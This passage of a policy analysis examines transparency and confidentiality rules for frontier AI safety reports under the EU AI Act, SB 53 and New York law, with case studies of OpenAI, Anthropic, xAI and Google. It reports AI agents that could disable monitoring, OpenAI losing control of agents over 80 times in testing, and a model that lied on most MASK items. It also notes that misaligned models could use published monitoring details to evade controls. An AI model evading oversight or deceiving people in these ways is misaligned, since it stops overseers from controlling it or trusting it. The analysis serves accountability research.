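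The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into Lagodinsky's complaint on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*. She asked the Commission to clarify its position that it can only judge the Code as a whole, according to her office's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. The inquiry could affect what companies must record about energy, but it doesn't concern public access to their files.

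The Commission has been slow to handle requests for less sensitive documents. In December 2025 a researcher asked it for records of who had taken part in drafting the Code and what they had submitted. The Commission missed its extended deadline and in February proposed that he narrow his request to 15 documents, although the submissions ran to hundreds. In April 2023 a non-governmental organisation asked for the trade department's documents on the proposed AI Act. The Commission widened access during an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, citing the passage of time. Model reports could also become easier to obtain as they age, because a report on a model that nobody uses any more will contain fewer valuable secrets.

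### Exemptions in California and New York

Section 22757.13 of California's law, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments and employees' whistleblower reports from the state's Public Records Act. Officials can therefore refuse a request for one of these documents without reading it, showing that release would cause harm or weighing the public interest. This protection is stronger than the EU's general presumption against disclosure, which a requester can try to rebut.

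An exemption allows officials to refuse a request for a document, but it doesn't usually forbid them to release it. The Office of Emergency Services may therefore have some freedom to publish an incident report that contains no trade secrets. It has much less freedom with internal-use assessments, because the section requires it to limit access to staff with a specific need to know.

The section doesn't mention the office's own notes or its letters to companies. A journalist could ask for the notes explaining why the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold. The office might still refuse under the Public Records Act's general exemption for investigative records. If OpenAI sent the office a notice about the attack, the journalist could also argue that the exemption for reports of critical safety incidents doesn't cover the notice, because the office says the attack wasn't one.

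New York's section 1422 exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from Article 6 of the Public Officers Law, the state's Freedom of Information Law. The text published by the New York State Senate appears to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts internal-use assessments that developers submit under section 1421, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. A journalist could argue that the exemption therefore doesn't cover them, but a court would probably reject this argument because section 1421 requires no such filing and section 1422 provides for developers to submit them confidentially.

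Neither state's exemption mentions safety frameworks. If New York's office used its rule-making power to demand unredacted frameworks, companies would have to rely on the ordinary exemption for trade secrets and commercial information. A court could then examine whether release would cause substantial competitive harm.

### Passing reports to other public bodies

Both states let officials pass some confidential reports to other public bodies, on different terms.

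| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pass reports on | Office of Emergency Services or Attorney General | the AI office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What they may pass on | incident reports and employees' reports | incident reports and internal-use summaries |
| Who may receive them | Legislature, Governor, federal government and appropriate state agencies | other governmental entities |
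| Risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security | officials "shall strongly consider" them | the office "may consider" them |
| Public records exemption after transfer | not expressly extended | expressly extended under Article 6 |

California's officials must weigh the risks before they send a report, but they may still send it. New York's office does not have to weigh those risks, and it must consider sending reports and summaries to the state's attorney general where appropriate, so New York's law favors sharing more than California's does.

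The difference in how the two states treat internal-use summaries could matter more. If a company's summary describes a serious danger from a model it hasn't released, New York's office can alert another agency. California's sharing clause doesn't mention these summaries, and the need-to-know rule makes it doubtful that the Office of Emergency Services could send one to the Governor, for example.

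A report that reaches another body may also be subject to that body's records law. New York's exemption can't bind a federal agency, which must apply the Freedom of Information Act. But that act's exemption for confidential commercial information would often cover an incident report. California's Legislature has its own open-records act, which section 22757.13 doesn't mention.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only if it has an arrangement with them that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

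### Fines, lawsuits and legislators

If the European Commission fines a company, it will have to explain what the company did wrong, and facts from confidential files may become public if it publishes that decision. Neither the Commission's regulation on fines nor the Act's article on fines expressly requires it to do so. The regulation lets the Commission require companies to mark their secrets, justify each claim and briefly describe each redacted passage. If a company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It may also disclose a genuine secret if there is an overriding interest, after giving the company a week to object. These confidentiality rules apply only to documents obtained for formal proceedings.

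In California, a lawsuit by the Attorney General could bring a company's internal documents into court. Court records are open by default, and a company that wants a judge to seal a record must usually show an overriding interest. If the company settles early, most of the documents will probably never reach the court file.

Legislators can seek documents from companies as well as from authorities. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that the Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee released the Commission's decision fining X €120 million. A congressional committee could similarly subpoena a model report from the American company that wrote it, and Article 78 would probably not stop the committee from publishing it.

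## What publication does for accountability

The state laws make safety frameworks and transparency reports available to everyone without a lawsuit or a legislator's request. For this to make companies more careful, someone able to judge the documents must read them and penalize the company in some way for what they reveal. The company must then change its conduct, not just its wording.

The laws require companies to publish and let attorneys general sue, but they don't require anyone else to act on the documents. Publication can still have an effect when no one does, because a company that expects critics to read its transparency report may run a test it would otherwise have skipped. Outsiders can rarely detect this, so publication may achieve more than the public disputes described below suggest.

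### Who reads the documents

| Reader | What they can judge | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and watchdog groups | whether the tests are sound and the report matches the framework | publish criticism, complain to officials |
| Journalists | whether the company kept a promise, usually with experts' help | reach a wide audience and press the company for an answer |
| Employees | whether the document matches what happens inside the company | object, report to the authorities, resign |
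| Business customers | whether the safeguards suit their own use of the model | buy from a competitor |
| Investors | whether the company risks lawsuits or a costly accident | sell their shares, press the managers |
| Attorneys general | most things, once they open an investigation | sue |

The people best able to judge a framework have little power over the company that wrote it. A researcher can show that a test is weak, but the company suffers only some damage to its reputation unless a customer, investor or official acts on the criticism.

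Employees know the most about a developer's daily practice, and a published framework gives them a definite standard to compare it with. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report catastrophic risks. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), those employees can sue over retaliation, but private citizens can't sue over the law's other duties.

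Customers are a weaker check on catastrophic risk than on ordinary defects. A bank that buys access to a model cares whether the model leaks the bank's data, but it has much less reason to pay extra for a lower chance of a pandemic, because nearly all the harm would fall on other people.

Investors may even push companies away from strict safety promises. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, cites a 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that the investors and computing suppliers who pay for expensive training runs won't tolerate safety promises that reduce returns. On that view, a company that publishes a strict promise may hear complaints from the people it depends on most. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety policies and campaigns for stricter ones.

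### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project also made the first prominent allegation that a company had broken SB 53. The allegation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. The model was the first that OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's system for classifying dangerous capabilities.

The group read the framework as requiring special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. It argued that OpenAI had released the model without them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and the group's interpretation wrong. OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability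 to work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked.

Other readers joined in within days. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. According to Gallagher, the AI commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

Even if OpenAI was right about the wording, it could still have misjudged the model. It admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and the judgement of its internal experts. In the model's system card, OpenAI wrote that results from simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". An improvement doesn't prove that the model had passed whatever level the company had in mind, but it is a reason to ask whether it had.

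The card's section on cyber safeguards summarizes a longer internal report, which OpenAI withheld partly because attackers might use it. Critics could identify the disagreement from the card but could not settle it. California's Attorney General could have demanded the internal report, but his office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No official finding on the complaint seems to be public.

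A court might also have found the case difficult. Judges often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and by analogy OpenAI shouldn't benefit from its own loose drafting. But a safety framework isn't a contract, and judges are usually reluctant to penalize anyone for breaking an unclear rule.

The same provision came up again after the attack on Hugging Face. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment (behaviour its developers didn't intend) for models it used widely inside the company. Because the provision was public, they at least had a specific promise to ask about.

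### The missing risk tiers

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document for regulators that is separate from its Preparedness Framework. The new document is both OpenAI's safety framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the EU's Code, so European readers did get a summary in this case. OpenAI is keeping the Preparedness Framework alongside it, and OpenAI (2026) describes that older framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements.

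The new framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It sorts models into three tiers for most of these. A model reaches the top tier for cyberattacks, for example, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with three releases: a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself, and GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that none of the three system cards assigned the models to the new tiers. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied and pointed to its tests under the Preparedness Framework.

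The missing tier may matter little for cyberattacks. OpenAI had publicly rated Astra "Critical", the highest level in its older framework, so readers could guess roughly where the model would fall in the new one. The missing tier for loss of control is harder to excuse because, according to the Midas Project, the older framework does not assess that risk.

In its new framework, OpenAI says it currently estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from loss of control. If it made such an estimate for Astra, SB 53 probably required OpenAI to summarize it in the system card. If it didn't make one, it may not have followed its framework.

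OpenAI could point out that it promised to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and that its framework describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory". It could also argue that it tested for some of the same dangers under other headings, such as a model's ability to speed up AI research. These arguments might succeed in court, but only because the promise was so loosely worded.

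Precise promises are riskier to publish than vague ones because anyone can compare them with the company's later results. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI published a rule against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time on that test. According to Gallagher, xAI replied that the rule didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

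Readers can still criticise a company for being vague, and from January New York will require companies to cover each topic "in detail". A company's other publications can also make a loose promise easier to check. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, it released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, and it's hard to argue that such a gain isn't material.

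Google first told the Midas Project that the evaluations of the older model applied. When the group asked again, Google said it had run additional safety evaluations. A week after the Deep Think release, Google published a model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model the group suspects was behind the update. The group got a better answer by asking again, though Google may have planned to publish the card anyway.

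### Anthropic's change to its pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain one of the industry's firmest promises, which was to put matching safeguards in place or pause if a model reached a certain capability. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the core commitment to pause, according to Gallagher. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

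Both versions were public, so outsiders could compare them, and people at Anthropic explained the change. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

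His unusually informative explanation exposes a problem with published thresholds. If passing a threshold means an expensive pause, the people who judge whether a model has passed it have a strong reason to say it hasn't. A reader who sees only the result can't tell how much that incentive affected their judgment.

Criticism did not reverse the change. A similar thing had happened in April 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk. In both cases, people learned through publication that a promise had become weaker, and the company kept the weaker version.

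SB 53 probably didn't require Anthropic to justify the February change, because the company had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher calls it much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached. OpenAI and Anthropic each now have both a legal framework and a voluntary policy. The duty to follow a published framework seems to have encouraged companies to keep their more demanding commitments in a document that isn't legally binding. The voluntary policy is still worth reading, and the ban on materially false or misleading statements can apply to what a company claims about it.

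### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The state could penalise breaches of SB 53, but the title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. California's unfair competition law also covers any unlawful business practice, so a breach of SB 53 could still become part of the case. No one seems to have announced a penalty under SB 53.

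OpenAI's public statements are central to California's complaint against the company. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly gave misleading assurances that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. He also alleges that it broke its own internal policies. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that he uses OpenAI's own reports against it, including one about agents that could disable the company's monitoring.

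A promise can therefore be costly to a company even if it isn't in a document that SB 53 requires. That cost could also exceed SB 53's penalties. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a court order governing how OpenAI behaves. An order that changed how the company tests its models could cost far more than a $1 million penalty. No court has ruled on the claims.

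The two companies' own announcements made the attack public, so publication under SB 53 didn't start this case. The attorney general served a subpoena at the end of September. According to the complaint, OpenAI replied with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The complaint also discloses that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Officials evidently needed more than the published documents, and they say they still don't have it.

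OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has published detailed technical and independent reports. The objection has some merit, because a company that publishes more gives prosecutors more to quote, which may make other companies less candid.

OpenAI did change its conduct after the attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised stronger controls on agents and more isolated places to test them. On 16 September it also published a framework for disclosing misbehaviour by its models, promising to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The reports OpenAI published that day still left out the Medicare breach. It's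 also impossible to separate the effect of public criticism from that of OpenAI's own wish to avoid another attack.

### What the scores measure

Individual disputes can't show whether companies as a group are becoming more open. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators about how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports an average score of about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

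The drop is partly due to changes in measurement, since the researchers revised the indicators and scored some companies, including xAI and Midjourney, for the first time. The index also gives much of its weight to matters such as training data, which the state laws barely cover. It shows that voluntary disclosure can decline, but it came out just before SB 53 took effect, so it can't show what the laws have done since.

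*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the quality of twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Companies generally failed to say in numbers how much risk they would accept, or at what capability they would pause development.

The researchers also calculated that a company could score 52 percent by adopting the best practice already found in any of the twelve frameworks. Critics can therefore point to a competitor that already does what a company calls impractical. The study was possible only because the frameworks were published, but it assessed what companies wrote, so a company could raise its score by writing a better framework and ignoring it. According to Gallagher, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded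 that the frameworks' effectiveness remains uncertain and that outside checks on compliance are limited.

### Restaurants, factories and surgeons

AI disclosure laws are too new for anyone to measure their effect on accidents, but economists have studied older disclosure rules.

In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their hygiene inspections. Inspectors had scored restaurants before, but diners rarely saw the results. Jin and Leslie compared cities in the county that adopted the rule at different times in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003). They found that inspection scores rose, restaurants' revenue began to depend more on hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20 percent.

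The evidence that diners and restaurants responded to posted hygiene grades is stronger than the evidence that anyone's health improved. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined the illness figures with more data. It argued that a salmonella outbreak in southern California had raised hospital admissions before grading began, and that the end of the outbreak, rather than the grades, explained the later fall.

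The US Toxics Release Inventory resembles the AI laws more closely, because companies report on themselves. A 1986 law made factories report how much of certain chemicals they released each year, and the government published the figures. Hamilton (1995) found that the release of the first figures in 1989 lowered the stock market value of the companies concerned by an average of $4.1 million that day. Konar and Cohen (1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries.

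Reported releases fell by nearly half over the first decade, but researchers dispute how much of the fall was real and how much was due to disclosure. New air pollution rules that came into force during the same years may also have contributed. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared companies' reports with measurements from government air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always match what the monitors recorded. For two chemicals, lead and nitric acid, the digits in the reports also did not appear to follow the pattern of genuine measurements. For most of the dangers covered in a frontier developer's report, there are no comparable outside measurements to check against.

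Disclosure can also do harm. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for hospitals and surgeons performing heart bypass operations. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but doctors could see warning signs that the adjustment did not include, so a surgeon could improve their published rate by avoiding patients who looked likely to die.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in the two states with those elsewhere, before and after publication. Operations shifted towards healthier patients, costs rose and sicker patients did worse. The paper concluded that the report cards had reduced patients' welfare, at least in the short run.

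AI companies have more freedom than those surgeons did, because they choose the tests as well as the models. A company that fears bad headlines can test less thoroughly, much as a surgeon could turn away a dying patient. Karnofsky's remark about pressure suggests that people inside a company feel it, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic gave in.

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) argue in *Full Disclosure* that disclosure works when people can easily use the information in decisions they already make, and when the company notices their response and finds it worthwhile to improve. With restaurant grades, diners see the grade at the door while choosing where to eat, inspectors grade every restaurant on the same scale, and owners quickly notice when customers stay away. The surgeons also noticed how readers responded, but found it easier to avoid difficult patients than to operate better.

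Safety frameworks do badly on most of these points. They are long, each company uses its own scale, and hardly anyone makes a routine decision that depends on them. Large business customers, insurers and government buyers could change this by asking for a particular standard before signing a contract. This would be easier if companies reported results against common thresholds.

### Whether disclosure replaces rules

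Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* argues that disclosure isn't enough for a technology whose risks SB 53 describes as catastrophic. It objects that the law doesn't make companies prove that their safeguards work. It compares the law with financial disclosure, which didn't prevent the 2008 crash, and nutrition labels, which haven't ended obesity. It calls for performance standards and strong enforcement alongside disclosure.

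These comparisons are weak evidence. Labels may have improved some people's diets without ending obesity, and finding out takes studies like the ones on restaurants and factories. The commentary's point about catastrophes is stronger. A dirty restaurant can lose customers for a month and then improve, but if a company's model helps cause a pandemic, any improvement comes too late for the victims, so public pressure has to work before the accident, when the evidence is weakest.

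Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has defended SB 53's lack of fixed standards. By Gallagher's account, he thinks the technology changes too quickly for lawmakers to know which standards are best, and that technologists should take the lead. Gallagher agrees that politicians shouldn't write the technical rules but objects to leaving them to the companies. Her model is American accounting, where an independent board of experts writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board, but frontier AI has no such board.

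So far, the evidence from California suggests that publication does not reduce demand for stricter rules. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI requested changes to SB 53 that go beyond disclosure. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that they include monitoring models during training and testing for signs that they might break into other organisations' systems. Governor Newsom has since signed two bills meant to strengthen safeguards and ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. A serious public incident probably did more to prompt these measures than any published framework.

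## What confidentiality does for security and candour

OpenAI withheld its longer report on GPT-5.3-Codex's cyber safeguards partly because attackers might use it. Companies also argue that competitors could copy what they read, and that a company will admit more to an official than to a journalist or plaintiff's lawyer. These arguments cover different information, since details that would help an attacker may be useless to a competitor, and the information a company most wants to hide may help neither.

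### What attackers could use

The table gives a rough idea of who could exploit the main kinds of detail in safety documents.

| Detail | Value to an attacker | Value to a competitor |
|---|---|---|
| A working method of getting past a safeguard | high | low |
| How a monitoring system decides what to flag | high | some |
| Specific protections for a model's weights, and their gaps | high | low |
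| The dangerous answers a model gave in a test | high | low |
| The model's score on that test | low | some |
| A new training technique | some | high |
| Plans for the next six months | low | high |
| Capability thresholds | low | low |
| Who approves a release and how staff raise concerns | low | low |

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch specific violations. A company can usually explain how it trains a model to behave well without exposing a particular weakness, but explaining exactly how its monitoring works may show people how to avoid it.

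The attacker could also be a model. Charnock and colleagues mention that misaligned models might use such information to evade controls. A description on a company's website can end up in a later model's training data, and an agent with internet access can look it up.

Thresholds and governance are much safer to publish, because nobody can build a weapon from knowing that a company adds safeguards at a score of 70 percent or that a committee approves each release.

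Secrecy also has a drawback for security, because it shuts out people who would find and report faults. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that after someone published a software flaw, the vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment.

The comparison with software has limits. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that software vendors can often patch a flaw quickly, while many of the weaknesses that AI misuse exploits are in society and can't be fixed quickly. If a company doesn't yet know how to block a method of getting past its safeguards, publishing the method mostly helps attackers.

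Peter Swire's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) suggests asking how often attackers can try to break a defence. Secrecy protects little when they can try repeatedly and share what they learn. People test the safeguards on public chatbots every day, so a company probably gains little by hiding their general design. A thief may get only one or two attempts at stealing a model's weights, so hiding how the company guards them is more useful.

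Charnock and colleagues give examples of outsiders finding faults in AI companies' defences. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. British and American government testers found ways around Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, and the companies used the findings to strengthen those safeguards. Because all these testers had access that the public lacked, their success supports giving skilled outsiders access more strongly than it supports publishing the details.

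### What competitors could use

The training methods and six-month plans in a company's model report would be useful to a competitor. The public loses little if the company withholds a training technique, because people can judge how dangerous a model is without knowing what made it cheap to train. The public loses more if the withheld plans include a forecast that the next version will pass a danger threshold. The company could publish that forecast without the release date or the method.

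Some commercial information could also affect safety if rivals read it. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company reveals a large shift of computing power towards its own AI research, competitors may feel compelled to speed up theirs. They suggest that companies publish broad figures and give exact ones to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements.

They also suggest short delays for some facts, such as which family a model belongs to. Delay suits commercial secrets because a six-month plan is of little use to a rival two years later, but it suits security details only if the company has fixed the weakness by then. Neither the EU's Measure 10.2 nor the state redaction rules set a date by which a company must release what it withheld.

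### Kolt's proposal

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving government the most information, including each model's architecture, data, computing power and planned uses, and details of training runs still under way. Other developers and independent experts would get risk assessments, evidence of dangerous capabilities, descriptions of safeguards, and accounts of incidents and near misses, but not the commercial information given to government.

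A developer would receive other companies' information only if it contributed its own. This rule is meant to stop companies from benefiting without taking part. The experts, from universities and civil society, would also advise officials on what to ask for.

If a model helped someone break into a network, for example, rival developers would learn what it did but not how its developer had trained it. The report could also leave out the developer's name, though officials would normally see it. Kolt and colleagues admit that readers may sometimes guess the developer from the tests described.

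The proposal restricts access to commercial secrets more tightly than access to dangerous information. In its biology appendix, only government gets the list of biological data used in training, but government, competitors and outside experts all get the results of tests on whether a model can explain how to make a pandemic pathogen. Kolt and colleagues rely on these readers to keep the results secure. Their cybersecurity appendix is stricter in places, giving only government the locations of data centres and known flaws in training software.

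No law has adopted the whole proposal, and neither the EU nor the states require developers to share information with each other. But in March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading developers, announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

Voluntary promises to inform governments can be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework half marks for information sharing, partly because the company promised only to "aim to share" information with authorities when a model posed an unmitigated risk to public safety.

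Kolt and colleagues say little about what ordinary members of the public should read. Charnock and colleagues fill that gap for models used inside a company. They want a short public report, redacted where necessary, and a fuller private one for regulators or trusted evaluators. They consider four items especially useful for the burden involved:

- the worrying behaviours the company monitors for, and its planned responses
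- how the internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models
- the safeguards on the internal models
- the share of changes to its training process that a human expert reviews, and how

But for now they leave each company to decide which details go into which report. This has the same weakness as Measure 10.2, because a company with something to hide makes that decision itself.

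### Whether people report more in confidence

Charnock and colleagues, citing METR, warn that pressure to publish could discourage companies from examining their own practices closely. Kolt and colleagues similarly warn that any legal duty to disclose test results may lead some developers to test less rigorously. Their point also applies to confidential filing, since a company may fear the regulator as much as the press.

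Aviation has the best-known system for encouraging candour. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing 92 people, after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. A United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began collecting pilots' reports of their own mistakes in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports through what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA doesn't use them as evidence against the people who file them.

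A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can also avoid a penalty, if the agency has found no other violation in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA has received more than two million reports, but it's impossible to tell from that total how much confidentiality contributed, because pilots also wanted protection from penalties.

Before 2001, Danish air traffic controllers rarely reported mistakes, partly because they feared punishment and press coverage. A 2001 law required them to report, protected them from punishment if they did so within 72 hours, and exempted the reports from freedom of information requests. The air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before, according to Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg's *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control*.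 Because the law changed several things at once, the whole increase can't be attributed to confidentiality.

The AI laws keep companies' filings confidential but give companies much less protection from punishment. The AI Office can use a company's filings when considering a fine, and New York's office must consider passing reports to the attorney general. California is already using OpenAI's admissions to state officials against the company in court. Even if a report is exempt from public records law, a plaintiff's lawyer can still ask a court to make the company hand over its own copy.

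Kolt and colleagues propose "safe harbours", rules that would protect companies from liability arising from what they report. The case for such protection is weaker for a large company than for a pilot, because a pilot usually gains nothing from an honest mistake, while a company may have saved time or money by taking a risk.

NASA also discloses more than California does. It publishes many of the accounts, with names removed, in a searchable database, so every airline can learn from them. California can't simply copy this approach, because there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which one was involved.

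The EU's experience so far gives little evidence that confidentiality alone makes companies candid. OpenAI and Anthropic filed incident reports confidentially, but the Commission still learned of some cases from the press.

### Secret ratings and published stress tests

American bank regulators publish some of their judgements about a bank and keep others secret. Examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on matters such as its capital and management, and the bank must not reveal its rating. One reason is that depositors who heard of a bad rating might withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail. That reason hardly applies to AI companies, because they don't hold deposits that customers could withdraw after a critical report.

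Since 2009 the Federal Reserve has also published the results of stress tests, which estimate how much large banks would lose in a severe recession. The first covered 19 banks and found that ten together needed about $75 billion in additional capital.

*The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, 2010) found that investors had largely worked out which banks would fall short in that test, but not by how much. Share prices fell at banks whose gaps were larger than expected. *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner, 2017) found unusually large price movements and heavy trading when results came out, and no sign that private analysts then did less research.

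Investors therefore learned from the regulator's results even though banks already publish detailed accounts. Readers of AI safety documents start with much less information, so they might learn more from an official's assessment of a model, if the official is competent.

Publication can also change how regulators behave. In 1989 Congress required American bank regulators to publish their formal enforcement orders. Kleymenova and Tomy (2022), in *Observing Enforcement*, compared orders before and after the change. Regulators issued more orders, intervened sooner and relied more on warning signs that the public could see. The orders also became more complex and used more standard wording. Uninsured deposits fell at the banks concerned.

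Secrecy may let a regulator wait longer before it acts. The changes in wording suggest that publication has a drawback, since regulators, like companies, seem to write more defensively when outsiders will read the result.

### Whether the authority can read, judge and act

A confidential file is useful only if the authority can act on it. Kolt and colleagues say a government body that receives sensitive reports must keep them secure, understand them, have the resources and legal power to respond, and be independent enough to do so impartially.

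The AI Office has the most people known to be working on the subject. Stan's (2026) *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* puts its evaluation unit at 36 people in late July, slightly below the "over 40" that the Commission had earlier told a member of Parliament. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people, including the unit for regulation and compliance, and expects about 40 more posts across the two units during 2027.

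Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that its early recruits included people from Oxford, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute. A panel of 60 independent experts also supports the office, and the Oxford professor Alessandro Abate has become its chief scientific adviser.

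Leadership and pay have been weaker points. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. Matthieu Delescluse, appointed head in January 2026, has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience in telecoms policy but had not worked directly on AI safety. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that recruitment is slow largely because EU salaries can't match those at AI companies.

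If ten companies each released three covered models a year, and each model needed one later update, the office would receive 60 long reports a year, more than one a week, along with incident reports and answers to its questions. Thirty-six people could read all of that, but they could not repeat many of the tests, so they would have to take most results on trust.

The office has begun to demand information from companies, but Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, still says enforcement is "not on the level" he would like (quoted in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

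California's reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, a much larger agency with a much broader job. The governor's 2026–27 budget gives it $3 billion and 1,914 positions, according to a California Senate budget paper. Its work includes disaster recovery, emergency communications and earthquake safety. It also oversees the state's cybersecurity centre, so it has some relevant expertise, but no figure for its AI staff seems to be public.

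The office has little power to act on what it reads. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that in November 2026 experts advising Governor Newsom recommended that the state be able to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. For now, enforcement depends on the Attorney General. His department asked for $4.3 million for its duties under SB 53, including about $250,000 a year for consultants, according to GovTech's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs*.

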